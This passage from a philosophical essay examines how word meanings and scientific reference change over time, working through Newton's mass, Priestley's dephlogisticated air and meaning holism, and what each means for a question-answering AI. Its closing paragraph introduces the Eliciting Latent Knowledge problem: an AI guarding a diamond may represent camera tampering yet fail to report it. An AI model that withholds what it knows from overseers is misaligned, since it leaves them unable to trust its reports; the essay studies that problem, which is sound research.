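All these methods measure usage, but whether an answer is true depends on the extension of its terms, meaning the things they apply to. An extension can change while usage stays almost the same. After the American redefinition of hypertension in 2017, the term applied to millions more people, but articles from 2016 and 2018 use it alongside the same words, such as "stroke", "salt" and "medication". The numbers that appear near the term may differ, but a few numbers have little effect on a method that compares thousands of contexts.

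A better detector would not solve this problem. If the SemEval readers had seen a sentence about hypertension from each of those years, they would probably have judged the two uses to be the same, because a sentence seldom gives the cut-off. A detector that matched their judgments perfectly would then have reported no change. The same is true of "extreme poverty" before and after the World Bank raised its poverty line.

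A word's usage can also change while the word still refers to the same things. Since 2006, writers have often described Pluto as "dwarf" or "demoted", but the name still refers to the same body. Changes in the usage of "planet" are harder to interpret. Astronomers have found thousands of planets around other stars since the 1990s, and much recent writing about planets discusses these. A detector that compared texts from the 1980s and the 2010s would probably report a large change in "planet", but much of it would come from these discoveries rather than the 2006 vote on Pluto.

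Many false alarms come from changes of topic. Goworek and Dubossarsky cite a 2025 study by Umarova and colleagues, who applied detectors to whole vocabularies instead of short word lists. Many of the words with high scores had moved to a different topic or field without changing meaning.

False alarms matter more in a whole vocabulary than in a test set because few of the vocabulary's words have changed. Suppose a detector flags 70% of the words whose meaning has changed and 5% of the rest. Of the 37 English words in SemEval-2020, 16 counted as changed, so the detector would flag about 11 of them and one unchanged word, and about 90% of its flags would be correct. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words of which 200 have changed, the same detector would flag 140 changed words and 490 unchanged ones, so only 22% of its flags would be correct.

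### What a question-answering system could use

A detector would be most useful to a system like Scientist AI for words with clearly separate senses, such as "plane" or "wanting". If most uses of a word in old texts fall into a cluster that is rare today, the system should be wary of pooling claims that contain the word. It could use each cluster's share in a given decade as the starting weight for that sense. These weights also work for words that have kept their old sense alongside a new one. *HALTT* gives the example of "snowflake", which is now also an insult, so the date of a text cannot settle which sense its author meant.

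The system would need enough text for this. Hamilton and colleagues tested their laws only on words that occurred more than 500 times in each decade they compared. Many technical terms are rarer than that, and text grouped by decade can't place a change in August 2006. "Gene" is difficult for a different reason. Biologists who count only protein-coding genes write about the same molecules and experiments as biologists who count all genes, so clusters might follow topics such as cancer or evolution and miss the difference in meaning that changes the gene count.

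For hypertension, the system would have to look for explicit definitions in guidelines, resolutions and the notes to statistical tables, and compare their cut-offs. An automatic search could find many of these definitions because they often use stock phrases such as "is defined as", but it would miss any change that nobody wrote down.

A detector also cannot tell whether a word's reference has changed along with its usage. Around 1900, physicists wrote about electrons in connection with cathode rays and the ether, a substance they thought filled all space. Physicists today write about electrons in atoms and computer chips, and no longer believe in the ether. The contexts have little in common, but most physicists would say the word has stood for the same particle throughout. Whether they are right depends on what fixes the reference of a scientific term, which a detector cannot determine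 by comparing contexts.

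## Whether a term keeps its reference when the theory changes

If "electron" has referred to the same particle since 1900, a system can use claims from that time as evidence about electrons and correct the false ones. Otherwise, the older claims are about something else, or about nothing. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about which of these happens when scientists replace one theory with another.

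Two good test cases are Isaac Newton's "mass", which physicists still use, and "dephlogisticated air", which chemists gave up more than two centuries ago.

In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated a red powder, mercuric oxide, and collected a gas in which candles burned very brightly. He later breathed some and reported that his chest felt light for a while afterwards. Priestley believed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, and that a flame in a closed jar goes out once the air has absorbed all the phlogiston it can hold. He concluded that a gas in which candles burned so well must contain hardly any phlogiston, so he called it dephlogisticated air. Antoine Lavoisier named the same gas oxygen and argued that materials combine with it when they burn. Chemists now agree that phlogiston does not exist.

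### Why Kuhn and Feyerabend doubted that theories correct each other

In 1962 Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend each argued that successive theories can be *incommensurable*, meaning they have no common measure. Part of their claim is that scientific terms get their meanings from the theory in which they appear, so scientists who adopt a new theory but keep the old words give those words new meanings.

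Textbooks often derive Newton's laws from Einstein's by assuming speeds far below that of light. Kuhn objected that the derived laws only look like Newton's. In passages collected in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton, 2017), he argued that "mass" in those laws still refers to Einstein's quantity, which is convertible with energy, whereas Newton's is not. He made a similar point about people who called Copernicus mad for claiming that the Earth moves. A fixed position was part of what they meant by "earth", so Kuhn thought they weren't simply wrong.

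Kuhn came to this view as a student, while struggling with Aristotle's physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* recounts that passages about motion seemed absurd to him until he realised that Aristotle's word also covered growth and other kinds of change. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn complains that readers usually ignore such passages or dismiss them as errors. An AI system that read Aristotle's "motion" in its modern sense would make the same mistake.

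The argument casts doubt on the idea that later theories correct earlier ones. To correct a claim, a scientist has to contradict it, and two people contradict each other only if they mean the same thing by their words. Suppose Newton writes that mass does not depend on speed and a later physicist writes that it does. If they mean different quantities by "mass", both can be right, like the two astronomy textbooks.

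Feyerabend extended the argument to observations. He thought that "The ball fell down" means, to an Aristotelian, that the ball's impetus pushed it towards its natural place, and to a Newtonian, that gravity pulled it towards the Earth's centre. If so, a prediction from one theory could never logically contradict a prediction from the other, even when the two sentences look like opposites.

Neither philosopher concluded that scientists cannot compare theories. Kuhn came to think that historians should learn the old vocabulary as a second language, without translating it. A system that followed his advice would keep a separate variable for each theory's version of a sentence. It would answer in Newton's vocabulary that mass does not depend on speed, and in Priestley's that Priestley did breathe dephlogisticated air. But it could not use relativity to correct Newton or oxygen chemistry to correct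 Priestley.

The conclusion depends on how much of a theory is included in the meaning of its terms. Feyerabend included so much that his view is a form of meaning holism, yet he allowed that a slight change in a gravitational potential does not change meanings. Norton points out that Feyerabend gives no reason why small changes in a theory should not cause small changes in meaning. Kuhn's claim about "earth" is also hard to accept, because people who disagreed about whether the Earth moves were standing on the same planet, and the word could not have referred to anything else nearby.

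### Reference by description

According to *descriptivist* theories, a term refers to whatever fits the description that speakers associate with it. David Lewis gave an exact version for scientific terms in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). He writes the whole theory as one sentence, *T*(*t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>*n*</sub>), where the *t*s are its new terms and people already understand all the other words. He then replaces the new terms with variables to get *T*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*n*</sub>). The new terms refer to the only set of things that makes this formula true, or to nothing if no set does.

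The view that a term refers to whatever fits its theory's description works well for "phlogiston". No substance escapes from all burning things and builds up in the air until the flame goes out, so the word refers to nothing. But if "dephlogisticated air" means air with the phlogiston removed, it refers to nothing either. A system that applied this view strictly would answer that Priestley never breathed dephlogisticated air, and would discard his accurate observations of oxygen along with his false theory.

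Most past theories contain some error, so a strict descriptivist would have to say that most past scientific terms referred to nothing. Hilary Putnam saw that this invites the inference that our own terms also refer to nothing, since later scientists may find our theories equally faulty. *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism* (Cummiskey, 1992) quotes Putnam's demand that a theory of reference block this inference. Lewis's version of descriptivism can be relaxed so that a term refers to whatever fits the theory closely enough, but then someone has to decide how close is enough.

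### Reference by naming

Around 1970, Saul Kripke and Putnam proposed a causal theory instead. They observed that people can talk about gold without knowing any description that fits gold and nothing else. On their account, someone first attaches a name to a thing or a sample, and later speakers inherit the reference from the people who taught them the word.

Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, imagined a distant planet just like Earth, except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" is a complicated compound, XYZ, instead of H<sub>2</sub>O. In 1750, before modern chemistry, people on both planets would have described their liquids the same way. Putnam argued that they were still referring to different substances.

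The causal theory makes it easy to correct old claims. Someone who wrote in 1750 that water is an element made a false claim about H<sub>2</sub>O, even though nobody yet knew water's composition. In the same way, Priestley's term "dephlogisticated air" named the gas in his flask, so a system should answer that he breathed dephlogisticated air and that it was oxygen.

But a naming event does not settle which kind someone has named. Anyone who says "cat" while pointing at a cat is also pointing at a furry thing, a four-legged thing and a living thing. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as", because the question is what the speaker names the sample *as*. Norton notes that the problem is worse for a quantity such as temperature. Pointing at a hot oven is not enough, and even with a thermometer the speaker has to explain what it measures, so the naming depends on a description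 again.

Putnam thought that people's interests affect which substances count as the same kind. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that he therefore cannot guarantee that scientific terms keep their reference when theories change.

The causal theory can also make it too easy for a term to refer, an objection Hao discusses in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*. Suppose chemists introduced "phlogiston" as a name for whatever makes things burn. Oxygen has a good claim to be that substance, so an AI system that followed the causal theory would have to answer that phlogiston exists.

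### Combining the two

The philosopher Stathis Psillos combines the two theories in an account he calls *causal descriptivism* and defends in *Causal descriptivism and the reference of theoretical terms* (2012). On his account, scientists introduce a term for whatever causes certain phenomena and associate the term with a *core causal description* of the properties by which the cause produces those phenomena. The term refers to whatever fits this description, even if many of the scientists' other beliefs about it are false.

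For "electron" in 1900, the core might be a negatively charged particle that makes up cathode rays and has a particular ratio of charge to mass. Since the core doesn't include the ether, physicists could give up the ether without changing what "electron" refers to. The core for "phlogiston" includes leaving a material as it burns, so that term still refers to nothing.

The weak point is the choice of which parts of a theory form the core that fixes a term's reference. Anyone who knows which parts of an old theory survived can put only those in the core, which guarantees that the old terms refer. A system would need a rule it could apply using the old texts alone, for example one based on the properties by which scientists of the time recognised the thing. Priestley recognised his gas by how brightly a candle burned in it and how long a mouse lived in it, so under this rule his term refers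 to oxygen. A system that instead took the core from the name "dephlogisticated air" would conclude that the term refers to nothing.

### One kilogram at 0.6 of the speed of light

Newton's "mass" is harder because relativity contains two quantities that it might refer to. *Rest mass*, *m*, is the same at every speed. *Relativistic mass*, *M*, grows with the speed *v*:

*M* = *m* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

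where *c* is the speed of light. For a body with a rest mass of 1 kg moving at 0.6*c*, the square root is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so its relativistic mass is 1/0.8 = 1.25 kg. The table shows which Newtonian sentences are true of this body if "mass" refers to one quantity or the other.

| Newtonian sentence | Relativistic mass (1.25 kg) | Rest mass (1 kg) |
|---|---|---|
| A body's mass does not depend on its speed | False | True |
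| Momentum equals mass times velocity | True | False |
| Force equals mass times acceleration, for a push at right angles to the motion | True | False |
| Force equals mass times acceleration, for a push along the line of motion | False | False |
| When two bodies collide and stick together, their masses add up | True | False |

According to relativity, the body's momentum is 0.75 kg times *c*, which equals 1.25 kg times its velocity of 0.6*c*. Multiplying 1 kg by that velocity gives only 0.6 kg times *c*. Accelerating the body by one metre per second squared takes 1.25 newtons if the force acts sideways and about 1.95 newtons if it acts along the line of motion, so multiplying either mass by the acceleration doesn't give the right force in both directions.

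For the last row, suppose two such bodies collide head-on and stick together without losing any heat. The combined body is at rest and has a mass of 2.5 kg, which is the sum of the two relativistic masses. The rest masses add up to only 2 kg. The physicist Lev Okun explains that many prominent physicists promoted relativistic mass in the early twentieth century partly because they wanted masses to add up and to measure inertia, as they do in Newton's physics.

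At low speeds, rest mass and relativistic mass are almost equal. At the Earth's orbital speed of about 30 km per second, relativistic mass exceeds rest mass by about 5 parts in a billion. Norton argues that Newton's and Einstein's theories assign the same mass to the Moon and that this is enough for "mass" to refer to the same property in both. The argument rebuts Kuhn's claim that the two theories are about wholly different things. But rest mass and relativistic mass both match Newton's figure for the Moon, so the agreement cannot show which of them Newton was referring to.

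The general theories of reference do not settle the question either. No quantity fits everything Newton believed about mass, so on a strict descriptivist account his term refers to nothing, and the system should reject any question that uses it. On a causal account, Newton could only have named a property of slow bodies, but these have both rest mass and relativistic mass, so the account does not determine which one he named. A causal descriptivist will lean towards relativistic mass if they treat inertia as the core of the concept, and will choose rest mass if they treat independence of speed as the core.

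### Did Newton's term denote both?

In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field concluded that there is no fact about which of the two quantities Newton's term denoted. He proposed that it *partially denoted* each of them. A sentence containing "mass" is then

- true if it is true whichever of the two quantities "mass" stands for,
- false if it is false whichever of them it stands for, and
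- neither true nor false otherwise.

By Field's rule, "The Moon has more mass than an apple" is true and "Force always equals mass times acceleration" is false. "A body's mass does not depend on its speed" and "Momentum equals mass times velocity" are neither true nor false. Joining the last two with "and" makes a false statement, because each of the two quantities that "mass" could refer to makes one of the claims false. Under this rule, then, Newton's error was to hold both claims together.

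If a system gave each reading a weight of one half, it would assign a probability of 0.5 to each of these two sentences and 0 to their combination. The 0 is right, but the 0.5 is misleading because, on Field's view, no further evidence about Newton or physics could settle which reading is correct. In the Scientist AI design, a statement-variable must be either true or false, so Newton's sentence could not name one until someone chose which quantity "mass" refers to. If a user asks whether mass in Newton's sense depends on speed, a system that follows Field should reply that Newton's term did not distinguish between two quantities, only one of which depends on speed.

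John Earman and Arthur Fine argued in 1977 that Newton's term "mass" denoted rest mass. Okun notes in *The Concept of Mass in the Einstein Year* that Newton defined mass as the amount of matter, and a body does not gain matter by moving faster. If Earman and Fine are right, an AI system asked whether mass in Newton's sense increases with speed should answer no, and should say that his formula for momentum is wrong at high speeds.

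A defender of rest mass can even keep that formula by measuring velocity differently. Dividing the distance the body covers by the time on a clock travelling with it gives a velocity of 0.6*c*/0.8 = 0.75*c*, and multiplying this by a rest mass of 1 kg gives the correct momentum. But Newton thought all clocks would agree and had no reason to prefer the travelling one, so this change seems to move the indeterminacy from "mass" to "velocity".

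Most particle physicists now use "mass" only for rest mass. In *The Concept of Mass* (*Physics Today*, 1989), Okun argued that there is only one mass in physics and that it does not depend on the observer's frame of reference. He cited a 1948 letter in which Einstein advised against the concept of relativistic mass because it had no clear definition. In *On Relativistic Mass*, Petkov defends the concept and disputes the letter's published translation, in which Einstein recommends expressions for momentum and energy "instead of" relativistic mass. Petkov thinks the German means "besides".

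In the present sense, the body has a mass of 1 kg at any speed. Physicists adopted this convention long after Newton's death to avoid confusion, so it isn't evidence of what he meant. If a textbook from 1950 states that mass increases with speed, the system should usually read this as a true claim about relativistic mass rather than as an error.

To answer most of Newton's own questions, an AI system would not have to choose between rest mass and relativistic mass. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, ties the reference of a theory's terms to the range of conditions in which the theory is accurate. The system can give one figure for the mass of a cannonball, because the two quantities differ too little to matter. It would need to ask which one the user means only at speeds where the difference affects the answer.

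### What Priestley breathed and what he said

We know from chemistry alone that Priestley breathed oxygen, because heating mercuric oxide releases oxygen and he breathed the gas he collected. But whether he *said* that he breathed oxygen depends on what his words referred to.

In work from 1978 onwards, Philip Kitcher argued that a term's reference can vary from one use to the next. Priestley referred to oxygen when he wrote "dephlogisticated air" to report on the gas in front of him, but to nothing when he meant whatever remains when phlogiston leaves the air. Kitcher calls the ways a community can fix a term's reference the term's *reference potential*. Priestley's term and Lavoisier's "oxygen" had different reference potentials, which explains why the two men often misunderstood each other. A historian can still translate many of Priestley's sentences one by one.

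Priestley's report that he had breathed dephlogisticated air was a true statement about oxygen, although he would not have put it that way. But his claim that common air turns into dephlogisticated air as it loses its phlogiston describes something that never happens. A system that follows Kitcher would use the first statement as evidence about oxygen and treat the second as a record of what Priestley believed. This suits a design that stores every claim as a separate communication act.

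The two uses are hard to tell apart. Suppose Priestley wrote, "Dephlogisticated air makes a candle burn brightly because it can absorb so much phlogiston." The first half sounds like a report on the gas in a jar, and the second half depends on the theory. He probably had both uses in mind, since he did not think they could differ. A system could accept the observation and reject the explanation, but it would then be using modern chemistry to decide what to keep.

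Bishop and Stich object to a different part of Kitcher's work, his use of reference to defend scientific realism, which is roughly the view that successful theories describe real things. They argue that philosophers often draw conclusions about what exists from claims about what words refer to, without defending that inference. A system should therefore treat experiments, including Priestley's, as the evidence that oxygen exists, and not count the claim that his words referred to oxygen as further evidence.

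Some of what phlogiston chemists wrote is useful even where their central term refers to nothing. *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth* (2011) argues that, under certain conditions, the parts of an old theory that made it successful correspond to parts of its successor. For example, chemists who said a metal was losing phlogiston were usually observing what chemists now call oxidation. If someone asks in Priestley's words whether iron loses phlogiston when it rusts, the best answer is no, with an explanation that the change he described is real but happens because the iron combines with oxygen.

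### Kinds that nobody had yet settled

In *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, the philosopher Joseph LaPorte argues that some terms had no definite extension until scientists gave them one. He says that earlier speakers used "fish" too vaguely for "Whales are fish" to be definitely true or false, and that biologists later gave the word a more precise meaning. He therefore rejects the usual claim that biologists discovered that whales are not fish.

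Jade is a real case that resembles Putnam's story about water. For thousands of years, Chinese craftsmen carved jade from a mineral now called nephrite. In the eighteenth century a similar stone, jadeite, began to arrive in quantity from Burma, and in 1863 a French chemist showed that it was a different mineral. People call both minerals jade, but jadeite would not be jade if the term had always referred only to the kind of stone in the original samples. A review of LaPorte's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes calling both minerals jade as something that experts simply decided.

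The jade case leaves open whether all such changes are decisions. Speakers may have cared more about jade's beauty and hardness than its chemistry, but wanted "water" to follow the underlying substance. The whale case is also mixed, because some old beliefs about whales were false whatever "fish" meant. But people who learned that whales breathe air and suckle their young would still have to decide whether to keep calling them fish. In 1818, sixty years after Carl Linnaeus classified whales as mammals, a New York jury decided that whale oil counted as fish oil under an inspection law.

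On LaPorte's account, a system should answer no to "Are whales fish?" in the present sense of "fish", but it should not say that a sailor who called them fish in 1700 was mistaken. It should still reject a claim from 1700 that whales have gills. Similarly, if "mass" was indeterminate until physicists settled on rest mass, their decision can make "Mass does not depend on speed" true today without making it true when Newton wrote it.

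A word's reference is indeterminate only when there are several good candidates for it. Papineau (1996) argues in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that theoretical terms have imprecise definitions, but that this is usually harmless because it does not normally make their reference indeterminate. "Earth" had one candidate throughout the Copernican revolution, and "electron" has had one since 1900. For words like these, an AI system can treat old claims as being about the same thing and correct them. For "mass" and "fish", it must first check whether the claim has the same truth value for every candidate.

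## Whether learning new facts changes what a question means

Kuhn and Feyerabend wrote about scientists who replace a whole theory. According to meaning holism, much smaller changes in belief could also change what a term means, because its meaning depends on all or very many of the beliefs that involve it. If so, a system that kept learning would keep changing the meaning of the questions it was supposed to answer.

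The history of "acid" makes it tempting to think that learning new facts changes what a question means. Lavoisier believed that all acids contain oxygen, and he named oxygen from the Greek for "acid-former". Around 1810 Humphry Davy argued that muriatic acid, now called hydrochloric acid, consists of hydrogen and chlorine and contains no oxygen. Chemists could have concluded that it wasn't an acid, but they eventually gave up Lavoisier's claim instead. It is hard to say whether they corrected a belief about acids or changed what "acid" meant.

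### From Quine to meaning holism

The usual argument for holism has three steps:

1. A word's meaning depends on its *inferential role*, which is what people infer from sentences containing the word and what they count as support for those sentences.
2. No principled line separates the inferences that fix a word's meaning from those that only reflect what people believe about the world.
3. All the inferences therefore help to fix the meaning, so a change in any belief may change it.

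In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, Rapaport defends a strong version of the first step. He holds that an expression's meaning is its role in the complete system of expressions. On this view, the inferences "It is an acid, so it tastes sour" and "It is an acid, so it contains oxygen" both contributed to what Lavoisier meant by "acid".

The second step comes from W. V. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). Philosophers called a sentence *analytic* if its meaning alone makes it true, as with "No bachelor is married", and *synthetic* if its truth also depends on the facts. Quine argued that every attempt to explain "analytic" relies on another notion, such as sameness of meaning, that needs explaining just as much. He agreed that truth in general depends on both language and fact. "Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if history had gone differently, and also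 if "killed" had meant "begat". But he denied that anyone can divide the truth of a single sentence into a part from language and a part from fact.

He also argued that observations test sentences "only as a corporate body", never one at a time. A chemist who found no oxygen in muriatic acid could abandon Lavoisier's claim, blame the apparatus, or suppose that the oxygen was bound too tightly to detect, as some chemists did for years. We can keep any sentence if we change enough others, and Quine thought that we could also revise any sentence, even a law of logic.

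The third step in this argument is that if nothing separates the inferences that fix meaning from those that don't, every inference is part of meaning. *Meaning Holism*, which defends the view, takes this step. Quine did not. He doubted that individual sentences have meanings of the kind philosophers wanted to explain. The third step is the weakest. Nobody can say exactly where "tall" begins, but it doesn't follow that everyone is tall. The lack of a line is also compatible with no inferences fixing meaning.

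### Fodor and Lepore's objections

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore's 1992 book *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* attacked holism, the view that every difference in belief changes meanings. No two people have exactly the same beliefs, so if holism is true, no two people share a concept. A cook who says that milk is an acid and a chemist who denies it would not be disagreeing. Nor could anyone change their mind, because the sentence they accept today would differ in meaning from the one they reject tomorrow (Block 1998, *Holism*). For an AI that learns from texts, no two papers would ever support or contradict each other.

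Holists often reply that people need only similar concepts. On this view, the cook and the chemist can talk about acids because they agree about vinegar, lemons and batteries. Fodor and Lepore answered that this reply presupposes shared meanings. To say that the two people share 90 of their 100 beliefs about acids, we must already know that they mean the same by "vinegar" and "sour", which holists say they never do. If the meanings of those words are only similar too, that similarity also needs explaining.

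Paul Churchland and others tried to measure similarity without counting shared beliefs. In 2000 Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell trained neural networks to name colours, using inputs coded in different ways. Colours whose representations lay close together in one network usually lay close together in the others, so the researchers could compare the networks without matching their individual parts. They still had to show the networks the same colours, and shared examples of this kind are harder to find for a term such as "mass".

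Even a good measure of similarity would not always settle whether an answer carries over. The old and new definitions of hypertension are very similar, yet they classify millions of people differently. A system needs to determine whether the remaining difference affects the sentence in question.

Another of Fodor and Lepore's objections targets the first step. The meaning of "brown cow" follows from the meanings of "brown" and "cow", but its inferential role does not follow from theirs. A farmer may believe that brown cows are dangerous without believing this of brown things or cows in general. If meanings combine this way and inferential roles do not, a meaning cannot simply be an inferential role.

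A more modest holism avoids some of these problems. An election result depends on every vote, but changing one vote seldom changes the winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism* points out that meaning could depend on all of a person's beliefs in a similar way, with many sets of beliefs producing the same meaning. The worries about communication and changes of mind would then largely disappear. Henry Jackman makes a related case in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, noting that holism's defenders, as often as its critics, assume that it makes meanings unstable.

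### Attempts to restore a line

*Molecularists* think that a small part of the web of beliefs fixes each word's meaning, so people with different theories can still mean the same thing by a word. The example in Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* is "chase", which might mean "try to catch". Someone could then learn anything about dogs and cars without changing what "chase" means. *Atomists*, including Fodor, think no part of the web fixes meaning. For them, a word such as "acid" gets its meaning from a connection to acids themselves, as in the theories of reference.

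Paul Grice and Peter Strawson defended the distinction between meaning and belief in 1956 with two examples. If a neighbour says that his three-year-old understands Bertrand Russell's theory of types, a difficult part of logic, we think he is wrong but know what would prove him right. If he says that his three-year-old is an adult, and insists that he isn't joking or exaggerating, we don't know what he means. People sort new examples like these in much the same way, which is evidence that they are recognising a real difference even if they can't define it.

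Their test works less well in science. In 1923 Johannes Brønsted and Thomas Lowry independently described an acid as a substance that gives up protons, and Gilbert Lewis described it as one that accepts a pair of electrons. Boron trifluoride has no protons to give, so it is an acid only by Lewis's definition. A chemist who calls it an acid is not obviously mistaken or confused.

Eric Lormand proposed that a symbol has several meanings at once, so some could stay the same when beliefs change. *Multiple Meanings and the Stability of Content* (Margolis and Laurence, 1998) examines this proposal. Lormand's idea resembles giving a sentence several statement-variables, and both leave open which one a user is asking about.

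Definitions are easiest to separate from findings where a community has written down which is which. The 2017 guideline defines hypertension by a threshold of 130/80 and presents the benefits of treatment as findings. A later committee can revise the definition too, as Quine would point out, but a system can still record which sentences served as definitions at a given time and treat changes to them differently from new findings.

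### Why Bayesian updating needs fixed propositions

A *proposition* is the claim a sentence expresses, as distinct from its words. Bayesian updating changes a proposition's probability from a prior to a posterior value, but assumes that the proposition itself stays the same. It doesn't cover a sentence that expresses one proposition before the evidence arrives and a different one afterwards.

Suppose a clinic uses systolic pressure alone to judge whether a patient has hypertension. Among similar patients, 20% have a usual pressure of 140 or more, 20% are between 130 and 139, and 60% are below 130. The patient's single reading is between 130 and 139. Such a reading occurs 60% of the time for people whose usual pressure is in that range and 20% of the time for everyone else. Let *A* be the proposition that the patient's usual pressure is at least 140, and *B* that it is at least 130.

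| | *A* (at least 140) | *B* (at least 130) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reading | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| After the reading | 0.14 | 0.57 |

The reading cuts the odds of *A* by a third and doubles the odds of *B*. If the meaning of "The patient has hypertension" switches from *A* to *B* during the update, the sentence's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.57. An observer who thinks the meaning stayed the same will wrongly conclude that the reading multiplied the odds by more than five.

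A system could also mix the two propositions in one calculation. If it starts from 0.20, the old probability of *A*, and doubles the odds to reflect the evidence for *B*, it gets 0.33, which is not the probability of either proposition. More readings may not correct the error, because the calculation started from the wrong number.

If holists were right that every new belief changes every meaning, no sentence would express the same proposition before and after an update. Bayesians usually stipulate that the propositions stay fixed. That is harmless in a calculation about dice, but it needs justification when a system learns language from its data.

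### When a new possibility comes to mind

Ordinary updating also requires a complete list of possibilities. Evidence rules some out or makes them less likely, but it cannot add one that nobody had thought of. Economists and philosophers call such an addition *growing awareness*.

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for it, *reverse Bayesianism*. When ordinary evidence eliminates a possibility and has no other bearing on the rest, the probabilities of the others keep their ratios. Karni and Vierø required the same when a possibility is added. If *P*<sup>+</sup> is the probability after awareness grows, then for any two of the old possibilities,

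*P*<sup>+</sup>(*A*) / *P*<sup>+</sup>(*B*) = *P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*).

Suppose a doctor in 1980 assigns a probability of 0.6 to stress and 0.4 to diet as the cause of a patient's stomach ulcer. A few years later she hears Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's proposal that a bacterium causes ulcers. If she gives the bacterium a probability of 0.5, she must keep the ratio of stress to diet at three to two, so stress falls to 0.3 and diet to 0.2. This rule doesn't determine whether 0.5 was the right probability for the bacterium.

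Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can be relevant to the comparison between old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair and are not just good friends. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise birthday party for you. Good friends do that, so friendship now looks more likely relative to an affair. But if you had thought an affair five times as likely as friendship, reverse Bayesianism would require you to go on thinking so.

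A defender of the rule could restrict it to cases where the new possibility doesn't affect the old comparison. The ulcer case may be one, although a doctor who thinks stress makes infections worse could disagree. The restricted rule is plausible, but its result depends mostly on someone first judging whether it applies.

In the formal model behind Scientist AI, awareness never grows, because Bengio and colleagues begin with a fixed, infinite collection of statements and require the prior to give every causal theory about them some probability. "A bacterium causes stomach ulcers" would have had its own variable long before Marshall and Warren proposed it. But a real system could not consider every theory, so it would depend on its Explainer to propose a few relevant statements at a time. It could therefore overlook a possibility and come across it later, as people do.

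New words are a further difficulty. "Quasars are very distant" had no meaning in 1950, because astronomers had not yet introduced the word "quasar". The collection is supposed to contain only meaningful statements, so its contents seem to depend on the language of a particular time.

### Retraining and the meaning of a query

In the formal model, new data change only the probabilities of statements. But in discussing how a trained system would come to interpret a sentence correctly, Bengio and colleagues write that the intended meaning is "fixed by its role in the surrounding network of constraints", such as translations and measurements. This claim is close to the first step in the argument for holism.

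Retraining on more data would add some constraints and remove others, so the same query might have a different meaning in the retrained system. Bengio and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and more data could equally make a meaning more fixed. If a word's meaning depends on how most texts use it, a few thousand new papers about acids would not change the meaning of "acid". The risk is greater for a rare term, or for one like "hypertension", where a short document can override the meaning assumed in many older texts.

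In a 2011 reply to Quine, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested a way to tell a change of meaning from a change of belief. Suppose a fully rational person learns a fact, *E*, and nothing else. If their new confidence in a sentence differs from the confidence they previously had in it *on the supposition that E*, the sentence has changed its meaning for them. In the clinic example, the old probability of "The patient has hypertension", given the reading, was 0.14, so a new probability of 0.57 shows that the sentence's meaning has changed.

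The test is hard to apply to people, since few are fully rational or have a definite conditional probability for every discovery. It is easier to apply to an AI that answers conditional queries. Developers could give the old version some of the new findings as context, ask it a question, and compare its answer with the answer from a version trained on those findings. If both versions estimated the same posterior perfectly, the answers would match.

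Real systems will also differ because their estimates are imperfect. These errors might affect all sorts of sentences, whereas a change in the meaning of "acid" should affect mainly sentences about acids, so the pattern of mismatches would help distinguish the two. The test would work only for findings short enough to fit into a query.

### A corridor with one more place

The problem becomes harder if a system's best theory no longer uses any of our concepts. In this literature, an *ontology* is the set of things and states that a model uses to describe the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) considered an agent that adopts a new ontology when its goal is stated in the old one. For example, a goal about the movement of atoms has no obvious meaning in a quantum theory that does not treat atoms as basic, clearly defined objects.

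De Blanc's method builds a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one. If the function *U* gives the value of each old state, the value of a new state is *U*(φ(state)). If the map is uncertain, it returns a mixture of old states, and the agent takes their average value.

To find φ, the method looks for the map that makes the two models behave most alike. It also builds a second map, written φ<sup>−1</sup> although it need not be an exact inverse, that leads from the old model to the new. Let *T*<sub>0</sub> and *T*<sub>1</sub> be tables of how an action changes the state in the old and new models, and let *A*<sub>0</sub> and *A*<sub>1</sub> be tables of what the agent observes in each state. The aim is that

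*T*<sub>1</sub> ≈ φ<sup>−1</sup> *T*<sub>0</sub> φ and *A*<sub>1</sub> ≈ *A*<sub>0</sub> φ.

It should be possible to predict an action's effect in the new model by translating the state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back. The same should hold in the other direction. A program adjusts both translation maps to reduce the total mismatch.

De Blanc tried this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor with four places and whose goal is to be at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best map from ten runs of the program matched each end to the corresponding end, so the agent's goal was still to be at the right-hand end. The map matched the middle place of the new corridor to the two inner places of the old one,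 each with a probability of about one half.

The same map could translate a question. Suppose a user who still believes the corridor has four places asks whether the agent is in the second place from the left. If the agent is in the middle of the five places, the map gives about 0.5. It gives this value because the user's concept doesn't fit the new corridor, even if the agent knows exactly where it is.

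De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. It is further limited for question-answering because it has to map every new state to some mixture of old ones, so it cannot indicate that an old concept corresponds to nothing.

### Finding human concepts in an AI's model

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies a similar problem for systems that learn their own models. It imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. A robber might steal the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. To predict the picture correctly, the AI would have to represent the tampering somehow, and the problem is to train it to report what it represents.

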